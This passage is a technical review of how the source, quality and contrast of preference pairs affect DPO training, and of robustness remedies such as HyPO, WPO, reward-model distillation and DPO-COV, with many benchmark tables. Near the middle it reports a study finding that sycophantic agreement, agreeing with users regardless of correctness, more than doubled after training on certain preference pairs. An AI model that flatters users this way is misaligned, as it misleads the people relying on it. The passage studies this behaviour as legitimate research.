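*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared on-policy and off-policy pairs on three models. Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with RLHF. Zephyr-7B was Mistral 7B with only supervised fine-tuning, and Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on the same chat data.

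All the prompts came from UltraFeedback. The off-policy pairs also came from that dataset and contained responses from a range of models. For the on-policy pairs, the current model wrote two responses to each prompt before each round of training. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both sets of pairs. Each round used its starting model as the reference policy.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

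| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, on-policy pairs improved Llama-3 three times as much as stored pairs did, but improved Zephyr less than half as much. After Zephyr had trained for one round on stored pairs, a second round on on-policy pairs added 12.5 points, while a second round on stored pairs added 3.0.

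That last figure may understate the value of stored pairs, because the second round apparently reused the same ones. When Zephyr trained on its own samples first, adding stored pairs in round two raised the score by 8.5 points. The two mixed orders also used different data. Zephyr wrote much better responses after a round on stored pairs, so the samples it generated for round two were better than those it generated when its own samples came first.

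Phi-2's AlpacaEval win rate fell with on-policy pairs, but its results are hard to interpret. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 5% has a sampling error of roughly 0.8 percentage points. Neither source of pairs helped Phi-2 much.

### High contrast first, high quality later

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model rarely writes anything the judge would rate highly, so its own samples provide little information about the judge's preferences, and training needs diverse pairs. By the later "preference fine-tuning" stage, the model has already roughly learned those preferences, and training needs high-quality responses.

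They tested this on Zephyr with a third set of pairs, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr but, like Zephyr's own pairs, came from a single model. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a randomly picked Llama-3 response to UltraFeedback's chosen one 58.8% of the time, after correction for length.

The Llama-3 pairs were also less diverse by Sun and colleagues' measure, the difference between the log-probabilities that the model in training gave to the chosen and rejected responses. This difference fluctuated widely during training for the stored pairs but stayed near zero for Llama-3's and Zephyr's pairs. It measures contrast within a pair and is a poor guide to how varied the dataset is as a whole.

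| Who wrote the pairs | Starting from fine-tuned Zephyr (8.1) | Starting from Zephyr after one round on stored pairs (20.8) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's models | 20.8 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13.5 | 29.3 |
| Zephyr itself | 13.7 | 33.3 |

The first column is the best evidence for the account. Llama-3's responses were better than the stored ones and just as off-policy for Zephyr, yet they improved Zephyr no more than its own responses did. So the stored pairs did not work better merely because other models wrote them. Contrast is a plausible reason, but UltraFeedback's responses also come from many models and vary more in style, and the experiment does not separate these factors.

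The second column fits the quality explanation less well. Zephyr's own pairs beat Llama-3's by four points, although Llama-3's responses still had the higher win rate (24.6 against 20.8). If quality were what mattered in the later stage, Llama-3's pairs should have done at least as well. The four-point gap looks more like a benefit of on-policy sampling itself.

### A test for when to switch

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to tell which stage a model is in. They start from an ideal distribution π_G, defined by

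p*(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ( log π_G(y₁) − log π_G(y₂) ),

which makes the probability of a response proportional to the exponential of its true reward. In their account, the better source of pairs is whichever is closer to π_G, the behaviour policy μ or the current policy π_θ.

That distance can't be computed, so the paper uses a ranking test instead. The test takes one response from each source and counts a source as correct if it gives the higher probability to the response that the judge prefers. The paper assumes that each source gives its own response the higher probability. A source is then correct exactly when the judge prefers its response, so the test only measures whether the judge prefers the model's responses or the stored ones.

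The current model writes two responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and PairRM compares each response with two stored ones. If the model's responses win more than half of these comparisons, it is then trained on its own samples. The test takes about 3% as much compute as one training epoch.

Before training, Llama-3 won 62% of its comparisons, Zephyr won 40% and Phi-2 won 23%. Zephyr's win rate rose to 66% after a round on stored pairs. (The paper's formula for this score reverses the two counts.) Adding Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B brought the number of starting points to 15. The rule picked the better source at 14 of them, though at four of those the two sources finished less than a point apart. It failed for Zephyr after an on-policy round, where the model won 58% of comparisons but stored pairs still helped more.

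The rule did worse in one case with SLiC-HF, another preference loss. After a round of training on stored pairs, Llama-3 won 66% of its comparisons, so under the rule it should next train on its own samples. Doing so cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

These results don't separate the stage of training from the quality of the starting model. The test compares the model's responses with the stored ones by the judge's standard. Sun and colleagues accept that the same model can be in either stage, depending on the dataset and the judge, so the stage doesn't depend on the model alone. Relative quality does not seem to be enough to predict which responses work better either. Fine-tuned Zephyr was far weaker than Llama-3, so the rule would presumably have recommended Llama-3's pairs over Zephyr's own, but the two worked equally well. A cleaner test would compare models that write equally well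 but have had different amounts of preference training.

### The quality of the chosen response

Pan and colleagues varied response quality directly. They used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama 3.1 model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had fine-tuned but not yet trained on preferences. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked the responses with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and built datasets from different ranks.

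| Chosen response | Rejected response | Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Changing the chosen response moved the score by almost 11 points, and changing the rejected one moved it by three. A better chosen response also widens the gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was roughly constant. A wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical. Other benchmarks moved less. The school maths score, for example, was 79.3 with the worst chosen responses and 80.4 with the best.

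Mixing in a 10% share of rejected responses written by the model itself raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. A 20% share did no better. With good chosen responses, truthfulness fell by about two points, so not every measure improved.

Taking all the rejected responses from the current policy turns DPO into something close to imitation. When β is small, the weight in the DPO gradient is about one half for every pair, and the average step is approximately

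(β/2) × [ E over chosen y of ∇ log π_θ(y) − E over y from π_θ of ∇ log π_θ(y) ].

The second average is zero. Multiplying ∇ log π_θ(y) by π_θ(y) gives ∇π_θ(y), and summing this over all responses gives the gradient of the total probability. The total probability is always one, so its gradient is zero. This leaves only supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In the experiment, this version of DPO scored 37.6 and plain fine-tuning scored 35.8.

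The cancellation happens because the rejected responses are random samples from the policy, including good ones. In ordinary on-policy DPO, a judge rejects the worse of two samples, so the cancellation no longer occurs and training still pushes the policy away from bad responses. The result therefore does not conflict with Tajwar and colleagues' finding that a negative gradient is beneficial.

### Better samples from the model itself

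Kim and colleagues raised the quality of the chosen responses without taking them from another model. They also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and UltraFeedback, but replaced each chosen response with the highest-scoring of several samples from the model. They trained on these pairs, then repeated the procedure with samples from the improved model.

The first model won 52.7% of comparisons against one that had trained on the original pairs. The second won 52.1% against the first and 58.6% against the original. Quality and on-policy sampling rose together in this design, and the second model also had an extra round of training, so it is unclear which of these caused the gains.

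Their theory isolates quality better, in a very simple setting. The ideal response to a prompt is a number, and the policy produces numbers around a mean that is off by δ, measured in units of the policy's spread. One response in each pair is an ordinary sample from the policy. The information a pair carries about the correct parameters is proportional to 1 + η, where η is the average squared distance of the other response from the policy's mean, in the same units squared.

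If the first response is also an ordinary sample, η is 1. If it is the best of a very large number of samples, η approaches δ². For a policy with δ = 3, selecting the best response raises the information per pair from 2 to 10. For a policy that is already correct on average, it halves the information because the two responses lie closer together. On this account, a good chosen response is most useful when it also differs greatly from what the policy usually writes, so contrast matters in a way that quality scores alone do not show.

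### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that models trained with DPO can exceed the quality of the chosen responses, which Pan and colleagues describe as a ceiling on what DPO can teach. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. The model averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks before this training, 56.1 after imitating the chosen responses, and 64.5 after DPO on the same pairs.

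In a toy experiment that illustrates the mechanism, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which three headings beat two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. The model had learned that more headings are better, and none of the pairs included a response rejected for having too many.

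In a realistic test, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs of responses from small models. They always labelled the larger model's response as the chosen one, without judging the responses. They compared this data with Ai2's own dataset for Tülu 3, which used responses from models of around 70 billion parameters and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgements.

| Preference pairs | Average over 11 benchmarks |
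|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Ai2's Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

Preference pairs helped even when the preferred response came from Qwen 2.5 3B, which was about as strong as the starting model on these benchmarks, or from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which was 11 points weaker. When GPT-4o relabelled the best set, its labels matched the size rule, which prefers the larger model's response, on 80.5% of pairs.

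Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated each model's responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the difference between the two models' ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen responses also helped, but only until they were about as good as the starting model's own.

Training the model to prefer 72B responses over 32B or 14B responses made it worse. The probabilities of both responses in a pair fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both are much better than anything the model would write. Tang and colleagues' weak results with pairs from a strong policy may have a similar cause.

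They prove a version of the idea for logistic regression. Here a model is a vector, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the true vector. Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 67% and 60% accurate, which correspond to cosines of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it along the difference between the teachers' vectors. Along the true vector, that difference is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so part of the movement is in the right direction although both teachers are worse than the student. The student improves if

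(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 × overlap,

where α_c, α_r and α_0 are the cosines for the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. The overlap is how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. In the example the left side is 0.072, so the overlap has to be below 0.09.

Unrelated errors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so most pairs of teachers meet the condition. However, language models trained on similar text may share more errors than unrelated teachers would. Training must also stop before the student picks up the teachers' mistakes.

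Pan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues started from the same model, so the starting model does not explain their disagreement about how much the quality of chosen responses matters. The choice of benchmark does not fully explain it either, because on AlpacaEval 2 the model trained on the small Qwen models' pairs scored 36.1 and the one trained on Ai2's pairs scored 32.8, although GPT-4o had rated Ai2's chosen responses higher. Pan and colleagues' poorer chosen responses may have been worse than the starting model's own, and Geng and colleagues also found that quality matters below that level. Checking this would require scoring the starting model's responses on the same scale. Even training on Pan and colleagues' weakest dataset, which had poor chosen responses and a small gap between chosen and rejected responses, raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 21.3.

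### How published recipes choose the writers

Ai2's *Tulu 3* (2024) compares preference pairs written entirely by other models with sets that include responses from the 8-billion-parameter model about to be trained. Including the model's own responses gave better average results, but even in the set labelled "strictly on-policy", another model wrote one response in each pair.

The effect of other models' responses depends on which side of the preference pair they are on. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, found that an even mixture of on-policy and off-policy responses worked well. Performance dropped when the model's own responses were either always chosen or always rejected, although the overall proportions were the same. The suggested explanation is that when a response's source predicts its label, the model can take a shortcut and lower the loss by recognising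 the source's style.

Ai2 later used delta learning for its Olmo 3 models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), further fine-tuning on reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B made Ai2's reasoning model worse. Pairing the same traces with poorer responses and training on the pairs with DPO made it better, as delta learning predicts.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the Olmo 3 preference data it analyses. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one in 125,000 pairs. A GPT model judged the responses in another 125,000 pairs, and a further 10,000 covered multi-turn conversations.

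In the Qwen pairs, one model always writes the preferred response and the other always writes the rejected one, so DPO can teach any difference between the two models along with quality. The same analysis found a possible example in sycophantic agreement, the tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. It more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after DPO, and was higher after training on the Qwen pairs alone than on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

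Response pairs from two fixed models do not always produce good benchmark results either. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B to write new responses for a preference dataset from OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model family. The new pairs underperformed, with an average drop of 3.0% in one setting. Geng and colleagues had matched the results of Ai2's data on a larger OLMo 2 model with a similar method, so the result may depend on the model being trained or on the two models that wrote the responses.

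### What separates the cases

Sun and colleagues' results can be sorted most directly because they kept the prompts, labeller and loss the same. Each row below compares two sources of pairs for one starting model and shows which source had more of each property. A model's own responses count as closest to π_ref because π_ref was the starting model in every round.

| Starting model and its win rate | Sources compared | Better responses | More contrast within pairs | Closer to π_ref | Higher final score |
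|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 24.6 | Stored and own | Own | Stored | Own | Own |
| Zephyr, 8.1 | Stored and own | Stored | Stored | Own | Stored |
| Zephyr, 8.1 | Stored and Llama-3's | Llama-3's | Stored | Not measured | Stored |
| Zephyr, 8.1 | Llama-3's and own | Llama-3's | Neither | Own | Equal |
| Zephyr, 20.8 | Llama-3's and own | Probably Llama-3's | Neither | Own | Own |

No single property predicts the results in the last column. For the weak version of Zephyr, the source with more contrast worked better, and when contrast didn't differ, neither source did better. For the two stronger starting models, the source closer to π_ref worked better, even when the other source had more contrast or probably better responses. The strength of the starting model therefore seems to determine which of the other properties matters, though the evidence comes from two model families and one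 benchmark.

Geng and colleagues also found limits on how far response quality can differ from the starting model's. Chosen responses far below the model's level helped less than their contrast with the rejected responses would predict, and pairs in which both responses were far above it made the model worse.

The evidence is weakest for distance from π_ref, because these studies varied it only by changing which model wrote the responses. A direct test would take response pairs of equal quality and contrast, group them by their probability under π_ref, and train the same model separately on each group.

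## Why a fixed dataset makes robustness harder, and what helps

The best preference pairs for one starting model may work badly for another, but a static dataset contains the same responses whichever model a developer trains on it. Robustness is also harder because the policy drifts away from the stored responses during training, users send prompts that the dataset does not contain, and some labels are wrong or biased. Online sampling helps with some of these problems more than others.

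### Drift during training

As the policy drifts away from the stored pairs, the responses it generates can get worse while its accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset stays high.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses an extreme case, a policy that picks each word independently and starts with all words equally likely. Suppose the two responses are identical except for one word, which is "months" in the chosen response and "years" in the rejected one. After enough DPO steps on this pair, the policy puts nearly all its probability on a response that repeats "months" from beginning to end, even though the loss on the pair keeps falling.

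Anyone who sampled a few responses would notice this at once, without any labels. Correcting it requires either a penalty for moving away from π_ref or a score for each new response. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that online preference training can expose ranking errors that don't show up in fixed comparisons, but only on responses that the policy produces.

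### Reuse with another starting model

Developers often train new models on preference pairs that older models wrote. These pairs contain the older models' typical mistakes but may not contain the new model's. The effect of this mismatch can be severe. In the APPS coding experiment by Xu, Fu and colleagues, DPO solved almost no problems when it started from a model that had only been pretrained, while PPO's performance fell only slightly.

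Online sampling removes the mismatch in the responses, because the new model generates them, but the reward model was still trained on the old responses and is used to score the new ones. The reward model's mismatch exists from the first step of training, whereas the mismatch caused by drift grows gradually.

### New prompts

A model trained on a fixed dataset must generalise to prompts the dataset doesn't include. Online methods can add such prompts to training without human labels, but Ivison and colleagues found that this helps only if the reward model can score the answers accurately.

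### Wrong and biased labels

Random labelling errors mostly weaken the signal. Suppose that, without errors, labellers would prefer one response to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of 1. If 20% of the labels flip at random, the observed rate falls to 64% and the fitted lead falls to 0.57. With enough comparisons, the model still learns which response is better. Datasets often have only one comparison per prompt, so the errors have to average out across prompts.

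More data of the same kind does not remove a consistent bias. Suppose labellers favour long answers, and each extra word affects their choices as much as 0.01 of additional reward. A reward model learns this bonus along with true quality. If two responses are equally good but one is 50 words longer, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 makes the ratio of the longer one's probability to the shorter one's e⁵, or about 148, times what it is under the reference policy.

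DPO and PPO share this optimum, so drawing new responses does not remove the bias. New labels from the same labellers would not remove it either.

### How well the implicit reward generalises

A developer who trains on new responses or new prompts needs either a separate reward model or the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy to score the responses. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on familiar and unfamiliar data.

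Lin and colleagues trained two Gemma models and Mistral 7B on one preference dataset at a time, either UltraFeedback, Chat Arena or HH-RLHF. They then measured how often the implicit reward and a separate reward model ranked pairs correctly, both on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs, the separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, so neither had an advantage. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. They report that the implicit reward's accuracy on those datasets was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

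Those datasets differ from the training data in both prompts and responses, so the researchers also tested each change separately with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. To change the prompts, they trained the rewards on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles, both labelled by the same group of people. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The implicit reward did worse in both tests. The second test closely resembles reusing a dataset with another model.

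Finally, they used each reward to label new pairs in two rounds of iterative DPO, again with the small Gemma model. The prompts came from a different collection than the reward training data. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Judge of the new pairs | Starting model | Offline DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
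| DPO's implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Both judges improved on offline DPO's score, the separate reward model by nearly four points and the implicit reward by only one. Each score can have a sampling error of about a point, so the difference is suggestive rather than conclusive.

The later experiments by Swamy and colleagues also favour a separate reward model, but in their tests it was already better on familiar data. This difference may arise because Lin and colleagues counted correct rankings, whereas Swamy and colleagues measured likelihood, which also depends on the size of the reward gap between the two responses.

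Tang and colleagues found little connection between a policy's ranking accuracy and the quality of its writing, so a DPO policy that ranks answers poorly may still write good answers to new prompts. Poor ranking matters most when developers use the implicit reward to label new data, because they then train the next round on its mistakes.

### What the remedies change

Researchers have tried to make preference training more robust by changing the penalty, the weight of each pair, the labels or the source of the responses. The table compares what each method requires beyond ordinary DPO.

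| Remedy | Main change to DPO | New responses during training | Separate reward model | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyPO | A KL penalty on the policy's own samples | Yes | No | No |
| WPO | More weight on pairs that are likely under the current policy | No | No | No |
| Reward-model distillation | Reward-model scores in place of binary labels | No | Yes, one or several | No |
| Pessimistic DPO | A penalty for neglecting the reference policy's responses | No | No | No |
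| DPO-COV | Less influence for suspect labels, plus terms for coverage and length | No | No | No |
| Online AI feedback | New pairs throughout training | Yes | No, a language model can judge | Yes |
| BPO | New pairs and a reference policy that moves | Yes | Optional, as the labeller | Yes |

### A KL penalty on new samples

HyPO, short for hybrid preference optimisation, minimises

L_DPO(π_θ) + λ KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

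Song and colleagues derived HyPO from their theorem on local coverage. They show that DPO would have the same guarantee as reinforcement learning if it searched only among policies within a KL divergence of 2R′/β from π_ref. Nobody can check every policy in advance, so HyPO replaces this limit with a penalty, and the developer tunes its strength, λ.

In each update, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs, and the current policy writes new responses to prompts from the dataset. The gradient of the penalty is the average over these new responses of

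log [ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] × ∇ log π_θ(y|x).

Minimising the penalty makes a response less likely if its log-ratio is above the average for that prompt. For example, when the probability of the weak summary "Advice needed." rises from 0.1% to 5%, its log-ratio is 3.9, and the penalty lowers that probability whenever the policy samples the summary.

Song and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with Pythia models and averaged the results over three runs.

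| Model | Training | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.17% | 44.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.44% | 27.07 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.39% | 68.95 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.50% | 48.98 |

HyPO therefore improved quality while moving less far from the reference policy. In a separate run of five passes over the data, it also limited the continuing drift seen under DPO. The results on chat were more modest. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with only the last four layers trained, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score was 26.0 before training, 28.4 after DPO and 30.7 after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of ten, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

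HyPO counters drift without a reward model or PPO's value model, but it requires generating extra text during training. Its penalty does not depend on quality, so it would lower the probability of "Advice needed." just as much if that were an excellent summary. Because the new responses have no labels, HyPO can keep the policy near π_ref but cannot identify which departures from it are improvements. It also does not correct any bias in the stored labels, although staying closer to π_ref may limit the effect.

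### More weight for pairs near the current policy

Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) keeps the stored pairs and changes how much each one counts. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, start from a thought experiment. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps them only if the same pair is already in the dataset with a label. If this continued indefinitely, each stored pair would appear in proportion to π_θ(y_w|x) π_θ(y_l|x). WPO skips the sampling and applies those weights directly:

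L_WPO = −E over (x, y_w, y_l) in D of [ w(x, y_w) w(x, y_l) log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) ) ],

where r̂ is the implicit reward and training treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient.

The probability of a whole response is too small and too variable to use as a weight. The weight is therefore the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, each divided by Σ_v π_θ(v)², the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that position. Without this division, text would get a low weight just because many words would fit. If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, the sum is 0.25 and each token has an adjusted value of 1. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the adjusted values are 1.10 and 0.12, so only the unexpected token lowers the weight.

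With training on UltraFeedback, WPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 score of a fine-tuned Mistral 7B from DPO's 20.6 to 24.4, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 28.2 to 33.8. Without the adjustment for uncertain text, WPO scored 22.0 on Mistral. WPO's weights also improved IPO from 25.0 to 29.4, but made little difference to SimPO, which went from 21.5 to 21.9. All scores are averages over five runs.

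Using only the rejected response to set the weight gave about the same results as full WPO, whereas using only the chosen response usually did worse than DPO. A plausible explanation is that lowering the probability of a bad response helps most when the policy still generates it. A good response can be useful even if the policy seldom generates it, but weighting by its probability reduces its influence.

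*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that WPO does not truly correct for off-policy data. A true correction would weight each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under μ, the policy that generated it. Suppose μ gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the current policy gives each 0.5. Weighting both by 0.5 leaves the first with nine times the influence of the second, because μ generates it nine times as often. Weighting them by the ratios, 0.56 and 5, gives them equal influence. WPO's thought experiment takes the stored pairs as given, so it omits μ's effect on which responses were stored.

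The exact correction is difficult to use on public data because μ's probabilities are usually unknown and the ratios for long responses can be very large. WPO still consistently improved on DPO in the experiments in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

WPO addresses policy drift and reuse of the dataset with another starting model, with almost no extra computation. However, reweighting cannot supply responses that the new model would write but the dataset lacks. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible policy, reweighting does not change the minimiser, so it can help only when the data or model is limited, or by making optimisation easier. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that WPO also keeps the relative loss, so a chosen response can still lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more.

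Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues accept that WPO does not close the gap with on-policy data. They built another dataset with six responses per prompt, five from the starting model and one from GPT-4 Turbo. Ordinary DPO on these newly labelled pairs scored 37.9 for Mistral and 44.2 for Llama-3, well above WPO on the stored pairs. Some of that gain may come from GPT-4 Turbo labelling the pairs, because the benchmark's judge is also a GPT-4 Turbo model. With purely on-policy pairs, Llama-3 improved more than with stored pairs but Mistral did slightly worse, in line with what Sun and colleagues later found for similar starting models.

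### Learning from several reward models

A binary label says which response is better but not by how much, and a single label gives DPO no finite target. Reward-model distillation supplies one. Fisch and colleagues first train a reward model on the preference pairs, then use it to score the responses. The policy learns to match the difference in scores by minimising

L_distill(r, π_θ) = E over (x, y₁, y₂) of [ ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − r̂(x, y₁) + r̂(x, y₂) )² ].

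If the reward model scores one response 1.5 higher than another and β = 0.1, the difference in the policy's log-ratios should be 15. The policy generates no responses during this training, and the developer can score all the responses beforehand. Because the pairs need no preference labels, a developer could add responses from a new starting model before training begins.

The policy still inherits the reward model's mistakes. To reduce this risk, the researchers use a family S of plausible reward models and look for a policy that does well under the least favourable one:

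maximise over π: min over r in S of [ E over y from π of r(x, y) − E over y from π_ref of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ].

The practical loss matches the reward model that is easiest for the policy to fit and adds a penalty for moving away from π_ref:

min over r in S of L_distill(r, π_θ) + γ KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ).

The paper presents the penalised loss as an approximation to the worst-case objective, but the approximation holds only if S includes all weighted averages of its members. If S contains only two reward models, and they rank a pair in opposite ways with equal strength, the worst-case objective would leave the policy at π_ref, whereas the practical loss, with a weak penalty, would follow one of the two models.

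The main experiment tested a bias towards or against long summaries. Fisch and colleagues trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and used it to relabel the pairs. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Each label still agreed with the oracle, but the selection created a misleading correlation between length and quality. They also trained an ensemble of five reward models on subsets with different proportions of long winners.

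In the sets where long summaries won half the time or less, every distillation method beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. In the sets where long summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. The first case is harder because the oracle tends to favour longer summaries. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy often ended up closest to a reward model with the opposite bias.

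This success depended on knowing what the bias was, because the researchers deliberately varied the ensemble's exposure to length. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model brought no gain. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias, the ensemble method did only slightly better than DPO, winning 49.7% of direct comparisons and losing 46.9%. Distillation from one model tied with DPO.

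Distillation mainly protects against biased data and overconfident learning from single labels. It requires training one or more reward models and doing one round of scoring. If all the reward models learned the same error from the labels, comparing them will not reveal it.

### Caution where the data are thin or the labels suspect

The penalty in the practical loss also works without a reward model. Fisch and colleagues' version of pessimistic DPO minimises L_DPO(π_θ) + γ KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). HyPO uses KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) instead, which changes what the penalty detects.

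Suppose π_ref gives a response a probability of one in a million, training raises it to 9.5%, and all other probabilities shrink in proportion. HyPO's divergence is then about 1.0, while the pessimistic penalty's is 0.1. If the response had started at one in a trillion, HyPO's would be 2.3 and the pessimistic penalty's would still be 0.1. The pessimistic penalty uses samples from π_ref, so it mainly stops the policy from giving much less probability to the responses π_ref usually produces. It takes less computation because the developer can collect those samples before training, but it does less to prevent responses that π_ref would almost never produce. In the experiments with length bias, pessimistic DPO had no advantage over the methods that used distillation.

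DPO-COV combines pessimism with protection against corrupted labels and long answers. The letters stand for corruption, over-optimisation and verbosity. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, give each stored pair its own noise term, which can explain a label that disagrees with the rewards. The loss for one pair is

λ ξ − βη log π_θ(y_w|x) − log σ( m + ξ ), where m = r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) + ω( |y_w| − |y_l| ).

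Here |y| is the length of a response, m is the chosen response's lead after an adjustment for length, and ξ is the size of the noise. The terms work as follows:

- **Corruption:** ξ is zero unless m is below log(1/λ − 1), and then it makes up the shortfall. This caps the pair's weight in the gradient at λ. With λ = 0.7, a pair that the policy ranks very wrongly has a weight of 0.7 instead of nearly 1.
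- **Over-optimisation:** the term with η makes the policy imitate the chosen responses, which keeps some probability on text that the dataset covers.
- **Verbosity:** ω attributes part of the preference for a longer response to its length, so the policy has less reason to become longer.

The cap cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct label on a pair the policy has not yet learned, so it reduces the influence of both.

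Chen and colleagues trained a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 7,000 preference pairs and measured length-controlled win rates against GPT-4.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.92% |
| DPO | 6.29% |
| Pessimism only | 5.50% |
| Corruption term only | 7.04% |
| Length term only | 7.30% |
| DPO-COV, all three | 7.61% |

The differences are small, and the full method is only 0.31 points ahead of the length term alone. Pessimism alone did worse than DPO. This comparison used labels that had not been deliberately corrupted, so it does not measure how many wrong labels the method can tolerate.

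DPO-COV's error bound shrinks as the dataset grows if the data cover the optimal policy's responses well enough and the total label noise grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of pairs. If a constant share of the labels is corrupt, the total noise grows in proportion to the dataset, and the bound stops shrinking. The guarantee therefore suits occasional bad labels better than a bias that all the labellers share. In practice, DPO-COV needs little more computation than DPO, apart from tuning three extra settings.

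A distributionally robust loss guards against a different problem, a change in how common each type of example is. The standard form minimises the highest average loss over all reweightings within a set distance of the original dataset. If that distance is measured by KL divergence, the worst case multiplies each pair's weight by exp(loss/τ), where τ shrinks as the allowed distance grows. With τ = 1, a pair with a loss of 3 has its weight multiplied by about twelve times as much as a pair with a loss of 0.5.

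Reweighting towards high-loss pairs can help if users ask about rare topics more often than the dataset suggests. It can also magnify the effect of labelling mistakes, because mislabelled pairs tend to have a high loss. DPO-COV limits the influence of such pairs, so the two kinds of protection can counteract each other. Prompts and responses that are missing from the dataset still have a weight of zero after reweighting.

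### New pairs and new labels

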